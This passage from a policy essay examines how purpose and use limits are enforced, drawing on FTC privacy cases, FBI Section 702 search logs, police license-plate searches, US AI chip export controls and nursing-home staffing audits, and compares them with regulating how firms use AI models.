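Two European cases show how people discover breaches. In 2019, Belgium's regulator fined a mayor €2,000 for sending campaign messages to people who had emailed him about a property matter, and who could see the misuse in their inboxes. In Hungary, the internet provider Digi copied customer data into a test database while fixing a fault, and left it there for well over a year until an ethical hacker got in and told the company. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that testing and repairs could be compatible with the original purpose, but that Digi couldn't keep the copy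 for longer than the tests required. The time limit was easier to apply than the compatibility test, since the regulator only had to know that the copy still existed.

### Collection or use?

In the United States, the main argument has been over whether to restrict data collection or data use. PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report to President Obama from his council of science advisers, favored rules on use. The council reasoned that sensitive facts often emerge only after a firm has collected the data, when somebody combines it with another source or invents a new way to analyze it. Limits on collection would therefore block valuable uses while missing many harmful ones. The council also thought policymakers should assume that data, once created, is permanent.

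Asking people for consent was not a practical alternative. Landau (2015), who also argued for controlling use, cites a 2008 estimate that the average reader would need 244 hours a year, or about 30 working days, to read the privacy policies of every website she visited.

To enforce limits on use, PCAST wanted firms to attach tags to data recording its source, its allowed uses and who had looked at it. Auditors or software could then compare actual use with the tags, and legal penalties would deter violations. Intelligence agencies and some financial firms already had early versions of this system. But the council doubted that regulators could do much about analysis alone. A firm could work out which of its customers were probably ill, and the rules would apply only once it published or acted on the result.

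Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, replied in Slate that supporters of use rules were really arguing for broad deregulation. O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices, will our privacy regulations be good enough?* reports that he thought violations would be undetectable. Library Chronicles' *Data use regulation* (2014) quotes his further argument that businesses would choose for themselves which uses were appropriate, and could attack any limits as censorship. A 2011 Supreme Court decision supported this last worry by striking down, on free-speech grounds, a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors.

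Others stressed how easily a firm can change its mind about what it does with data. Brookman and Hans (2013), in *Why Collection Matters*, list five dangers of letting companies hold data: breaches, snooping by employees, unwanted new uses, government access, and the chilling effect of being watched. They think internal controls could fully prevent only the unwanted new uses, and even then the controls might weaken, or a new owner or a bankruptcy court might take over the data. Schneier (2014), in *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, guessed that companies preferred rules on use because they expected to loosen them gradually once they had the data. His guess is more plausible because PCAST's working group included Craig Mundie of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt of Google, though their membership doesn't make the group's arguments wrong.

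Bedoya and Vladeck (2014) objected that a use rule has to name harmful uses in advance, and that governments change their minds about what is harmful. In 1942, Congress repealed the confidentiality protections for census data, and the Census Bureau then gave the War Department block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived. But Bedoya and Vladeck also describe a case where only a use rule could have worked. The retailer Target identified pregnant customers from their purchases. Target would have had the purchase records anyway, so a limit on collection wouldn't have helped, but a ban on medical profiling might have.

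Both sides were partly right. PCAST was right that firms will hold a great deal of data whatever the law says about collection, and Hoofnagle was right that outsiders will struggle to see how firms use it.

### Holding data and holding a model

A firm with a capable AI model is in a similar position to one with a large database. It can put the model to a forbidden use without altering it, its internal policy can change with its management, and nobody can list in advance everything the model might do. Some people also object to anyone holding so much power, however they use it. In a lecture on mass data collection, described by Schneier (2016) in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that the collector's power to interfere in people's lives is itself a harm, even if the collector never uses it. People who worry about a company keeping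 a very powerful model for itself make much the same argument.

The comparison fails in one respect, because restricting what a model can do is likely to sacrifice more good uses than restricting what data a shop may collect. A shop can sell shoes without knowing a customer's date of birth, so it loses little by not collecting it. But a developer can't easily train a model to find security holes for defenders without also making it useful to attackers, so withholding that ability from attackers would probably withhold it from defenders too.

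Detecting violations also works differently for AI than for data. People can ask a firm for a copy of the data it holds about them, but if a firm uses a model secretly, no obvious group of people has a right to ask about it. But running a large model at scale takes a lot of computing power, while anyone can search a customer list on a laptop. If the firm rents the model, the supplier may also be able to see the requests. Hoofnagle's claim that violations are undetectable may therefore be less true of AI than of data, at least for firms that don't run their own models.

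### Phone numbers given for security

The United States has no general law on purpose limitation like Europe's. *Beyond Data Ownership* calls the principle "underutilized" in American law. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, mostly acts against firms that break their own promises, so a company can weaken this enforcement by promising very little. The agency also usually settles. Hoofnagle nevertheless regards its work as the country's most important regulation of information privacy, according to Tushnet's *Chris Jay Hoofnagle, Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy (2016)*.

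Facebook and Twitter both sold advertising using phone numbers that people had provided to protect their accounts. Facebook requested the numbers for a security feature between November 2015 and March 2018, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*. The FTC alleged that Twitter used phone numbers and email addresses from more than 140 million users in the same way between 2014 and 2019.

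In 2018, outside researchers Giridhari Venkatadri, Alan Mislove and colleagues added a new phone number to a Facebook account purely for security. Using Facebook's own advertising tools, they found that advertisers could target the number within weeks. They didn't need access to Facebook's records because the forbidden use was visible in a product Facebook sold to the public. The same test could not have detected an internal use, such as studying which users knew each other. Twitter disclosed its own misuse in 2019 and called it inadvertent.

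Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty, which the FTC (2019) described as almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy or data security penalty worldwide. Most of the case concerned Facebook's sharing of data with app developers. A 2012 order had barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it shared people's information, and the FTC alleged that it kept giving developers data about users' friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop, but the FTC alleged that some of the sharing continued until at least June 2018.

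The penalty equaled about a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. It required a privacy committee on Facebook's board and quarterly certifications from Mark Zuckerberg, who could face personal penalties if they were false. It also banned Facebook from using phone numbers collected for security to target advertising. An outside assessor, paid by Facebook, has to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say.

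Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 to settle an FTC data probe, a little over $1 per affected user. According to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022), the FTC can't fine companies for a first violation of this kind and could demand the payment only because Twitter was already under a 2011 order. A firm with a clean record can therefore often misuse data once without risking an FTC fine.

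In a more recent case, the FTC alleged that General Motors collected data on how and where people drove, then sold it to agencies whose reports insurers used to set prices. In January 2026 the FTC finalized an order that bars GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years but imposes no fine. The 1970 credit reporting law was important to the case because it gave drivers the right to see their files. One driver whose insurance premium had risen by 21 percent requested his from the data broker LexisNexis and found records of 640 trips.

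California has a purpose limitation rule, and in July 2025 its attorney general used it against Healthline, a health information website, which paid $1.55 million. Healthline had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people read, including titles that suggested the reader had a particular disease.

The FTC has also moved toward limiting how long firms keep data. In June 2026 it finalized an order against Illuminate Education, a school software company that had failed to protect data on more than 10 million students. Alston & Bird (2026) sees the order as a sign that the agency now expects firms to hold less data and delete it sooner. An inspector can check a deletion schedule without having to determine how the firm intended to use the data.

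### Banning the tool and deleting the model

Some FTC orders make firms give up technology as well as data. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it. It stopped using the system after Reuters investigated.

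The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. To prove a violation, an inspector would only have to find the tool in use, as with a sector ban. But Rite Aid was already bankrupt, and it closed its last stores in 2025.

The FTC had ordered firms to delete models or algorithms before. Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms* quotes a report that describes this as treating algorithms like other ill-gotten gains. The cases involved Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data; Everalbum, whose photo app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition; and WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data without proper parental consent. After one such order,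 Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues concluded in *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI* that regulators would not hesitate to order a company to delete a model.

Making a firm delete its model has an advantage over a fine because the regulator doesn't have to estimate what the misuse was worth. The firm loses the model whatever its value. This sanction also suits breaches of purpose limits, since a firm that deletes only the data can keep most of what it learned from them.

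But deletion often comes late. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave about 3 million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The New York Times reported this in 2019. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, on March 30, 2026, with no monetary penalty (Ho, 2026, *Three Million Dating Photos Trained a Facial Recognition AI*). *Clarifai deletes 3M OkCupid photos after FTC privacy settlement* (Tech and Business, 2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC a week after the settlement that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. After 12 years, any model from 2014 would have lost nearly all its commercial value.

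Deletion is also difficult to prove. A firm can show an inspector that a file is gone from one server, but it can't easily show that no copy exists elsewhere. It could also have used the answers of a model trained on the misused data to train a new one, a method called distillation. An order that covers only models trained directly on the misused data would miss the new model, while an order that also covers every model derived from them might include most of the company's products. Regulators may hesitate to issue the broader order, particularly if the misused data was a tiny part of the training data.

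The FTC already seems less keen on making firms delete data and algorithms. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that, on the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people saw this remedy as among "the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open. In 2025 the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) describes a change in how the agency treats products with both lawful and unlawful uses, and predicts that it will demand evidence of harm to consumers.

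### The FBI has to give a reason

PCAST's idea of logging each use has had its hardest test inside government. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those to and from Americans, without individual warrants. FBI staff could search this data for information about an American only if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A 2024 law largely ended searches solely for evidence of a crime.

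An April 2022 opinion from the court that oversees the program described more than 278,000 improper searches. In one case, an analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the grounds that foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough with foreign influence to justify a search. The analyst's reason sounded legitimate, and the reviewers could reject it only by checking it against the facts.

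By then the FBI had changed its systems. Until June 2021, staff who searched several databases at once searched the Section 702 data by default, often without meaning to. Afterward they had to select it, and needed a lawyer's approval to run a batch of 100 or more searches. From the autumn of 2021, they also had to write a reason specific to the case before reading the results of a search for an American. Previously, they could choose a ready-made reason.

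The table shows how many times the FBI searched this data for Americans, according to the annual reports of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| Year to November | Searches for Americans |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The FBI's internal auditors also found that fewer searches broke the rules, with violations in 18 percent of those sampled from the year before the changes and 4 percent of those sampled from afterward. The surveillance court, which is separate from the FBI, noted an improvement too.

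The FBI made several changes within a few months, so it is hard to say how much the written reasons contributed. The default setting probably explains much of the fall in volume. The 2021 figure was also inflated by one large hacking investigation, which accounted for more than half of that year's searches. The written reasons more plausibly affected the error rate, since people who have to explain a search may notice that they have no good reason for it. The default setting may be the more useful lesson for a regulator of AI use, because it prevented violations without requiring anyone to judge a purpose.

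The recent totals also leave out searches that FBI staff made with a filter. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that staff had been using the filter to find particular people's communications with surveillance targets. The FBI hadn't counted this as searching, so staff didn't have to follow the rules for searches. The department's lawyers decided that it was searching. This is a problem even if nobody intended to evade the rules, because a log covers only the actions its designers thought of as uses.

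### License plates and the word "investigation"

Police departments across the United States share cameras that read license plates, many run by the company Flock Safety. An officer who looks up a car must type a reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Some officers typed only "investigation", from which an auditor can learn almost nothing. Others typed "protest" without naming a crime.

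Search logs sometimes reveal more about the purpose of a search than the agency's public explanation does. In May 2025, a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman's car and logged the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said his office was worried about her safety. Documents that emerged months later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

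Some officers enter false reasons for their searches. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for the license plates of his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times over about four months, giving reasons such as a missing child or a drug investigation. Each entry looked ordinary on its own. Anyone who sorted the log by license plate would have quickly seen the pattern, but someone had to think to do that.

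The name in a search log can also be wrong. In Illinois, a federal drug agent used a local detective's password to run searches for immigration enforcement, which state law didn't allow, and the log recorded the detective as the user.

After news organizations reported on immigration and abortion searches, Flock began blocking searches of cameras in certain states if the typed reason mentioned a purpose that state law prohibited. This will stop some officers who don't know the law. But officers who do know it now have a reason to write less and can just type "investigation", in which case auditors lose the honest entries that revealed the problem.

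A log that users can't edit is good evidence of which account was used to run a search, and when. The stated reason for the search is only a claim, but it commits the user to an explanation that an auditor can check later. It is most useful when it refers to something outside the log. If an officer has to enter a case number, an auditor can open the case file and see whether the car appears in it. If the officer can just enter "investigation", the reason is too vague to check.

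A log shows much less about what happens after the search. An officer can read a result on the screen and pass it on by phone, and an insurer's employee can look up a claimant's medical record for a valid reason and remember it when setting next year's premium. AI logs would have the same gap, though they might provide better evidence of purpose, because a request to an AI model often describes the task, while a plate number doesn't show why somebody wants it. For example, a manager who asks a model to "rank these employees by risk of joining a union" has largely stated the purpose. But the manager could instead ask for a summary of 200 personnel files and rank the employees himself, and the log wouldn't show why he wanted the summary.

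## End-use rules in export control

A foreign buyer can falsely write "civilian research" on an order for a machine tool, just as a police officer can type "investigation" into a search log to cover an improper search. Export officials have faced this problem for decades. They combine end-use controls, which depend on the buyer and its plans, with list-based controls, which depend only on the product's specifications. The United States has applied both to AI chips since October 2022 and has revised them several times as companies found ways around them, so the chip rules allow an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches.

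### Specifications, names and purposes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, keeps a list of products with both civilian and military uses. An entry might cover machine tools that can position a cutter more precisely than a set limit. The exporter compares the product's data sheet with the entry, then looks up whether the destination country requires a license. The buyer's plans don't matter up to this point. The controls also cover software, and in June 2026 the department used them to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models.

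End-use controls can cover products that aren't on the control list. A dairy pump may need no license, but the same pump needs one if the seller knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant. Other rules cover military uses in China, Russia and some other countries. End-user controls name particular buyers. The best known is the Entity List, to which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 142 organizations in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Sellers generally need a license to send these buyers even ordinary American products, and BIS granted only 16 new licenses in the last nine months of that year.

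A seller can't escape an end-use control by asking no questions. In export law, "knowledge" of a prohibited use includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoided the facts. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer who knows little about the product or declines routine installation. A seller who notices one is supposed to resolve the concern before shipping.

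The buyer usually has to state in writing where the product will go and what it is for. BIS reviews the license application with other departments and can attach conditions. It processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. Officials can also conduct what BIS calls end-use checks, visiting the buyer before approving a license, or afterward to see whether the product is still there and being used as promised.

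A listed company can get around a list of names by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Exporters had barely begun to investigate who owned their customers when BIS suspended the extension six weeks later. The suspension was for a year, in exchange for China suspending its own export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

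### One chip and its lawful relatives

The first AI chip limits, in October 2022, required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. First, its processing score, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), had to be at least 4,800. This score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

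Nvidia's H100, then its best AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832, more than three times the limit. It also exchanges data at 900 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions and needed a license.

Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers. It had the same TPP but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no license. Slower connections hinder training a model across thousands of chips, but good engineers can work around much of this problem. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024.

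In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition on connection speed and covered every data center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also wanted to stop companies from combining many weaker chips to get the same computing power, so it introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The rule also covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

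Once the H800 needed a license, Nvidia designed the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, 1.3 percent below the 2,400 limit. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB per second) | Density | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
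| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free to sell | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

The H20 was poor for training models but good for running finished ones, which often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, and neither version of the rule had counted memory speed. In April 2025 the government closed this gap too, by requiring a license for the H20 and comparable chips. That summer it agreed to license the H20 after all, in return for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

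None of these redesigns was illegal or secret. With a numerical limit, a company knows exactly what it may sell, and Nvidia had a large market for chips just below each limit. It announced the A800, an older chip with the same change as the H800, about a month after the first rule, while BIS took a year to respond. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, BIS brought the 2022 and 2023 rules into force before public comment ended, partly to stop customers from stockpiling chips in advance.

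The licensing terms of January 2026 loosened the limits considerably. BIS used to refuse licenses by default for advanced chips going to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review. It has the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory, and its TPP is more than six times that of the H20. Nvidia's B200 doesn't qualify, because its TPP is about 36,000.

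The technical limits only determine which chips a company may apply to sell on these terms. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the exporter must also certify that US supply is sufficient, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and meet conditions on checking customers and remote access. The chips can be tested in a laboratory, but compliance with the customer conditions depends on what happens in a Chinese data center for years afterward.

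### Renting the chips instead

Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully buys 1,000 H100s for a data center near Kuala Lumpur, and a developer in Shanghai rents them over the internet. No chip enters China, but the developer can train nearly the same model as it could if it owned the chips. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

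Tighter technical limits couldn't have solved this problem without also cutting off Malaysian customers, because an H100 has the same TPP whoever is logged in. To stop the developer in Shanghai, the rule has to depend on who is using the chip, and the user may change from one day to the next.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips for their own data centers abroad. Since 2023, the rules had required a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. In May 2025, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chips worldwide, which left some doubt about whether the older requirement still applied. A year later, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Quartz reports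 questions about whether Chinese AI companies had meanwhile bought chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. Nobody has published a count, and the guidance let data centers keep using the chips they had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

BIS regulated remote access in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. A seller now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP above 12 million across all the chips these customers can use.

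Each H100 counts for 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, as do 334 B200s or 5,068 H20s. The 1,000 H100s in the Malaysian example total 15.8 million, so the data center is covered if it rents all of them to the developer in Shanghai, but not if it rents out only 700. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s total about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for modest research without anyone needing a license, but not a cluster like the one that trained V3.

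A data center operator could try to stay below the threshold by splitting the work. Two sites with 500 H100s each for Chinese customers would have 7.9 million apiece. The rule adds them together if they are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance work as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This may be sensible compliance, but an operator could also use it to split a large Chinese customer's work among sites that are separate only on paper.

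The rule also applies when the use changes. If the Malaysian data center serves local banks at first and takes on the developer in Shanghai two years later, it may need a license then, even if it bought the chips from someone other than Nvidia. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

Two exemptions could cause problems. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. These systems run on the same chips as language models, so a customer could rent a cluster for recommendations and use it for something else. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to buyers who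 aren't allowed to have them. Companies with American headquarters don't need these licenses, but they must report monthly.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule calls for data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who indirectly owns them. Cloud companies already check customers for other purposes, but tracing a customer to a parent company in Shanghai can mean following a chain of holding companies through several countries.

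### Visiting the buyer

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Only 54 took place before BIS granted a license, and the rest took place after shipment. These figures cover all the products BIS controls, and it doesn't report how many checks involved AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks very few exports to China after they ship. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, out of 1,786,369 exports, or about one in 10,000. This ratio somewhat understates BIS's coverage of risky exports, because most of the exports were presumably ordinary goods that needed no check, and BIS tries to select the risky ones.

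BIS also lost track of some checks it had selected. Of 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024, auditors found 99 still open, including 23 that had never taken place. Staff hadn't added the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks to a watch list, so later license applications might not have received extra scrutiny. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, partly because the software couldn't send reminders. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth about $1.75 million in total, so the lapse is better evidence of poor management than of how many AI chips went missing.

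In June 2025, BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Such officers, stationed at US embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 percent of that year's end-use checks. If there were 12 all year, each did about 135 on average, or two to three a week. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* describes a single officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region central to chip smuggling.

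More recent counts differ. A congresswoman said at a 2026 hearing that "only 11" officers were conducting checks overseas, according to Lokmat Times. In written testimony in July, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, counted 25 enforcement officials abroad, a figure that may include new arrivals or people with other duties. He asked Congress for 65 officials abroad, and for 669 enforcement positions in total instead of 299.

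An officer visiting a data center can count its chips and compare serial numbers, which is good evidence that nobody has moved them. But this won't reveal whether the data center is secretly renting the chips to a prohibited customer, because the chips stay in their racks. To enforce the remote-access rule, BIS therefore needs to see who the customers are and how much computing power they use, and hiring more officers to count chips won't provide that.

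### Penalties and missing chips

A Senate subcommittee complained in 2024 that BIS's fines were too small to make companies comply. BIS has since reported a rise in civil and criminal penalties, from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Most of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025 came from one case, in which Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, paid $95 million for supplying parties in China on the Entity List. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for exporting chipmaking equipment to a listed party. Because single cases can be this large, annual totals are a poor guide to how likely an ordinary offender is to pay a penalty.

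The Applied Materials penalty was the legal maximum, which in large cases is twice the value of the goods. If a seller makes $40 million in extra profit on $100 million of illegal sales, the most it can owe in civil penalties is $200 million. For a seller that cares only about money, breaking the law is therefore profitable when the chance of paying that penalty is below one in five. Criminal charges change this calculation, because individuals face up to 20 years in prison. But both of the large civil penalties fell on American companies whose offices and assets the government could reach, while an intermediary abroad can close and reopen under another name.

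In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. This is the largest chip case so far, and the charges are still unproven. Assuming each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the servers would contain about 62,000 chips.

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached the country illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports, court cases and accounts from people in the trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, refers to billions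 of dollars' worth of smuggled chips, based on Justice Department cases. Prosecutors find only some of the smuggling, so their cases could give a minimum if the courts accept the charges. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies legally rented abroad.

End-use checks don't show how many chips go missing either. In the State Department's separate program for arms exports, a little under a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials choose suspicious cases to check, so the share for all exports is probably much lower. To estimate the number of missing chips, BIS would have to check some buyers at random.

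### The two kinds of rule on the four tests

| Test | List-based controls on chips | End-use controls on chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | A calculation from the data sheet | Depends on the customer's ownership and plans |
| Observation | Anyone with the chip can test it, but finding it is hard | Officials need the data center's customer records |
| Substitution | Redesigned chips, or renting abroad | New company names, split sites, a false purpose |
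| Sanction | Selling without a license is enough for a civil penalty | Officials must usually prove what the seller knew |

List-based controls are much more clearly defined than end-use rules and easier to prosecute. A company that sells an H100 to a buyer in Beijing without a license has broken the rule even if it made an honest mistake, although the penalty would probably be smaller. To prove a violation of the remote-access rule, officials have to show that the seller knew about the customers or deliberately avoided finding out.

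Compliance with list-based rules is easier to observe than compliance with end-use rules, but by less than it seems. A list-based rule on AI chips still depends on the destination, and a chip sent lawfully to Singapore can be re-exported. Once chips have left the first buyer, officials have the same trouble finding them under either kind of rule.

Workarounds for list-based controls seem easier to detect than evasion of end-use controls, and they seem to give the buyer less. Nvidia's redesigns were public, and each gave China a chip that was worse in some respect than the one it replaced. BIS could see the redesigns and revise its thresholds, though slowly. A Chinese company that rents chips through a front company gets the best ones available, and BIS may never find out.

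The remote-access rule relies on both approaches. It applies only to chips already on the list, and it measures "significant" use in TPP. An end-use rule covering every computer a Chinese company might rent would be hopeless to enforce. BIS has reduced the number of data centers it needs to watch by limiting the rule to a few kinds of expensive chip from a handful of suppliers. A rule on ordinary AI use inside firms would have no similarly short list of products and suppliers.

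### Lost sales and the case for security

Chip companies object that the controls cost them sales and help their foreign rivals. When the government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mostly for H20 stock it could no longer sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. Nvidia argues that Chinese customers will buy from Huawei instead, giving Huawei more money to improve its chips. If that happened, the United States would lose both the revenue and the power to restrict what China buys.

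The security argument is that computing power is scarce in China and essential to the most capable AI, including AI with military uses. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supported the claim of scarcity in 2024 when he said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. On this view, controls are worthwhile even if some chips are smuggled in, because those chips cost more, arrive late and come without the manufacturer's support.

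Neither side can show what would have happened without the controls. Nvidia's losses appear in its accounts, but American rules did not cause all of them, since Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying its chips in 2025. The benefit to security is harder to measure, because it consists of models that Chinese developers trained later than they otherwise would have, or never trained. The January 2026 terms are a compromise that may satisfy neither side. They let Nvidia recover some sales of the H200, but they also supply China with a far better chip than the H20, which the US government had restricted nine months earlier.

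Exporters also bear the cost of finding out what the rules require. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes slower licensing and less contact between BIS and the public, although by BIS's own figures the average wait rose by only two days. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) likewise finds BIS emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. Reduced contact matters more for end-use controls than for lists, because a small exporter can read a TPP limit for itself but may need advice on whether a new customer in Singapore, with a vague website and a large order, is a warning sign. Nvidia can afford to hire people for this, and it announced an expansion of its export control program on November 30, 2026, the week its chief executive was due to testify before Congress.

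## Records, inspections and audits

Most evidence of how a firm uses AI comes from the firm itself, so regulators have much the same problem as an export officer who can count the chips in a data center but can't see who is renting them. The firm has the most control over its own reports, somewhat less over auditors it hires, less again over inspections it knows about in advance, and less still over surprise inspections. It usually has the least control over records, such as payroll, that it keeps for another reason and whose errors somebody else would notice.

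This order is only a rough guide to reliability, since a careful firm's own report can be more accurate than a hurried inspection. But researchers have compared the two ends of the list directly in American nursing homes.

### Payroll against self-report

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, used to rate nursing homes partly on staffing figures that the homes reported themselves and CMS rarely checked. The figures covered only a short period around each home's annual inspection. In 2016 CMS began collecting payroll data. According to *Staffing Patterns in US Nursing Homes During COVID-19 Outbreaks*, homes must now report the hours each nurse and aide worked each day, with an identifier for each worker, using payroll and contract records that CMS can audit.

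Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski compared the staffing levels reported by 15,399 nursing homes with the homes' payroll data from April 2017 to March 2018. About 70 percent of the homes had reported more direct-care staff than their payroll data showed, and the gap was widest at for-profit homes, according to McKnight's Long-Term Care News. KFF Health News reported that the payroll figures were 12 percent lower on average.

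Medicare objected that the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently, and the nursing home industry said the results weren't directly comparable. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but the change in staffing between periods was also part of what the researchers found. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Stevenson works, staffing rose around the time of an inspection and returned to normal after the inspectors left. Some homes may therefore have truthfully reported staffing levels they kept up for only a few weeks. The comparison can't show how much of the 12 percent came from false reporting and how much from temporary increases in staffing.

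Payroll is harder to inflate because a home that invents hours has to pay somebody for them or falsify a record that the worker and the tax office also see. But the home still submits the data itself, and a salaried nurse earns the same for a 40-hour week as for a 55-hour one, so it is hard to tell her hours from her pay.

### Inspections that homes can predict

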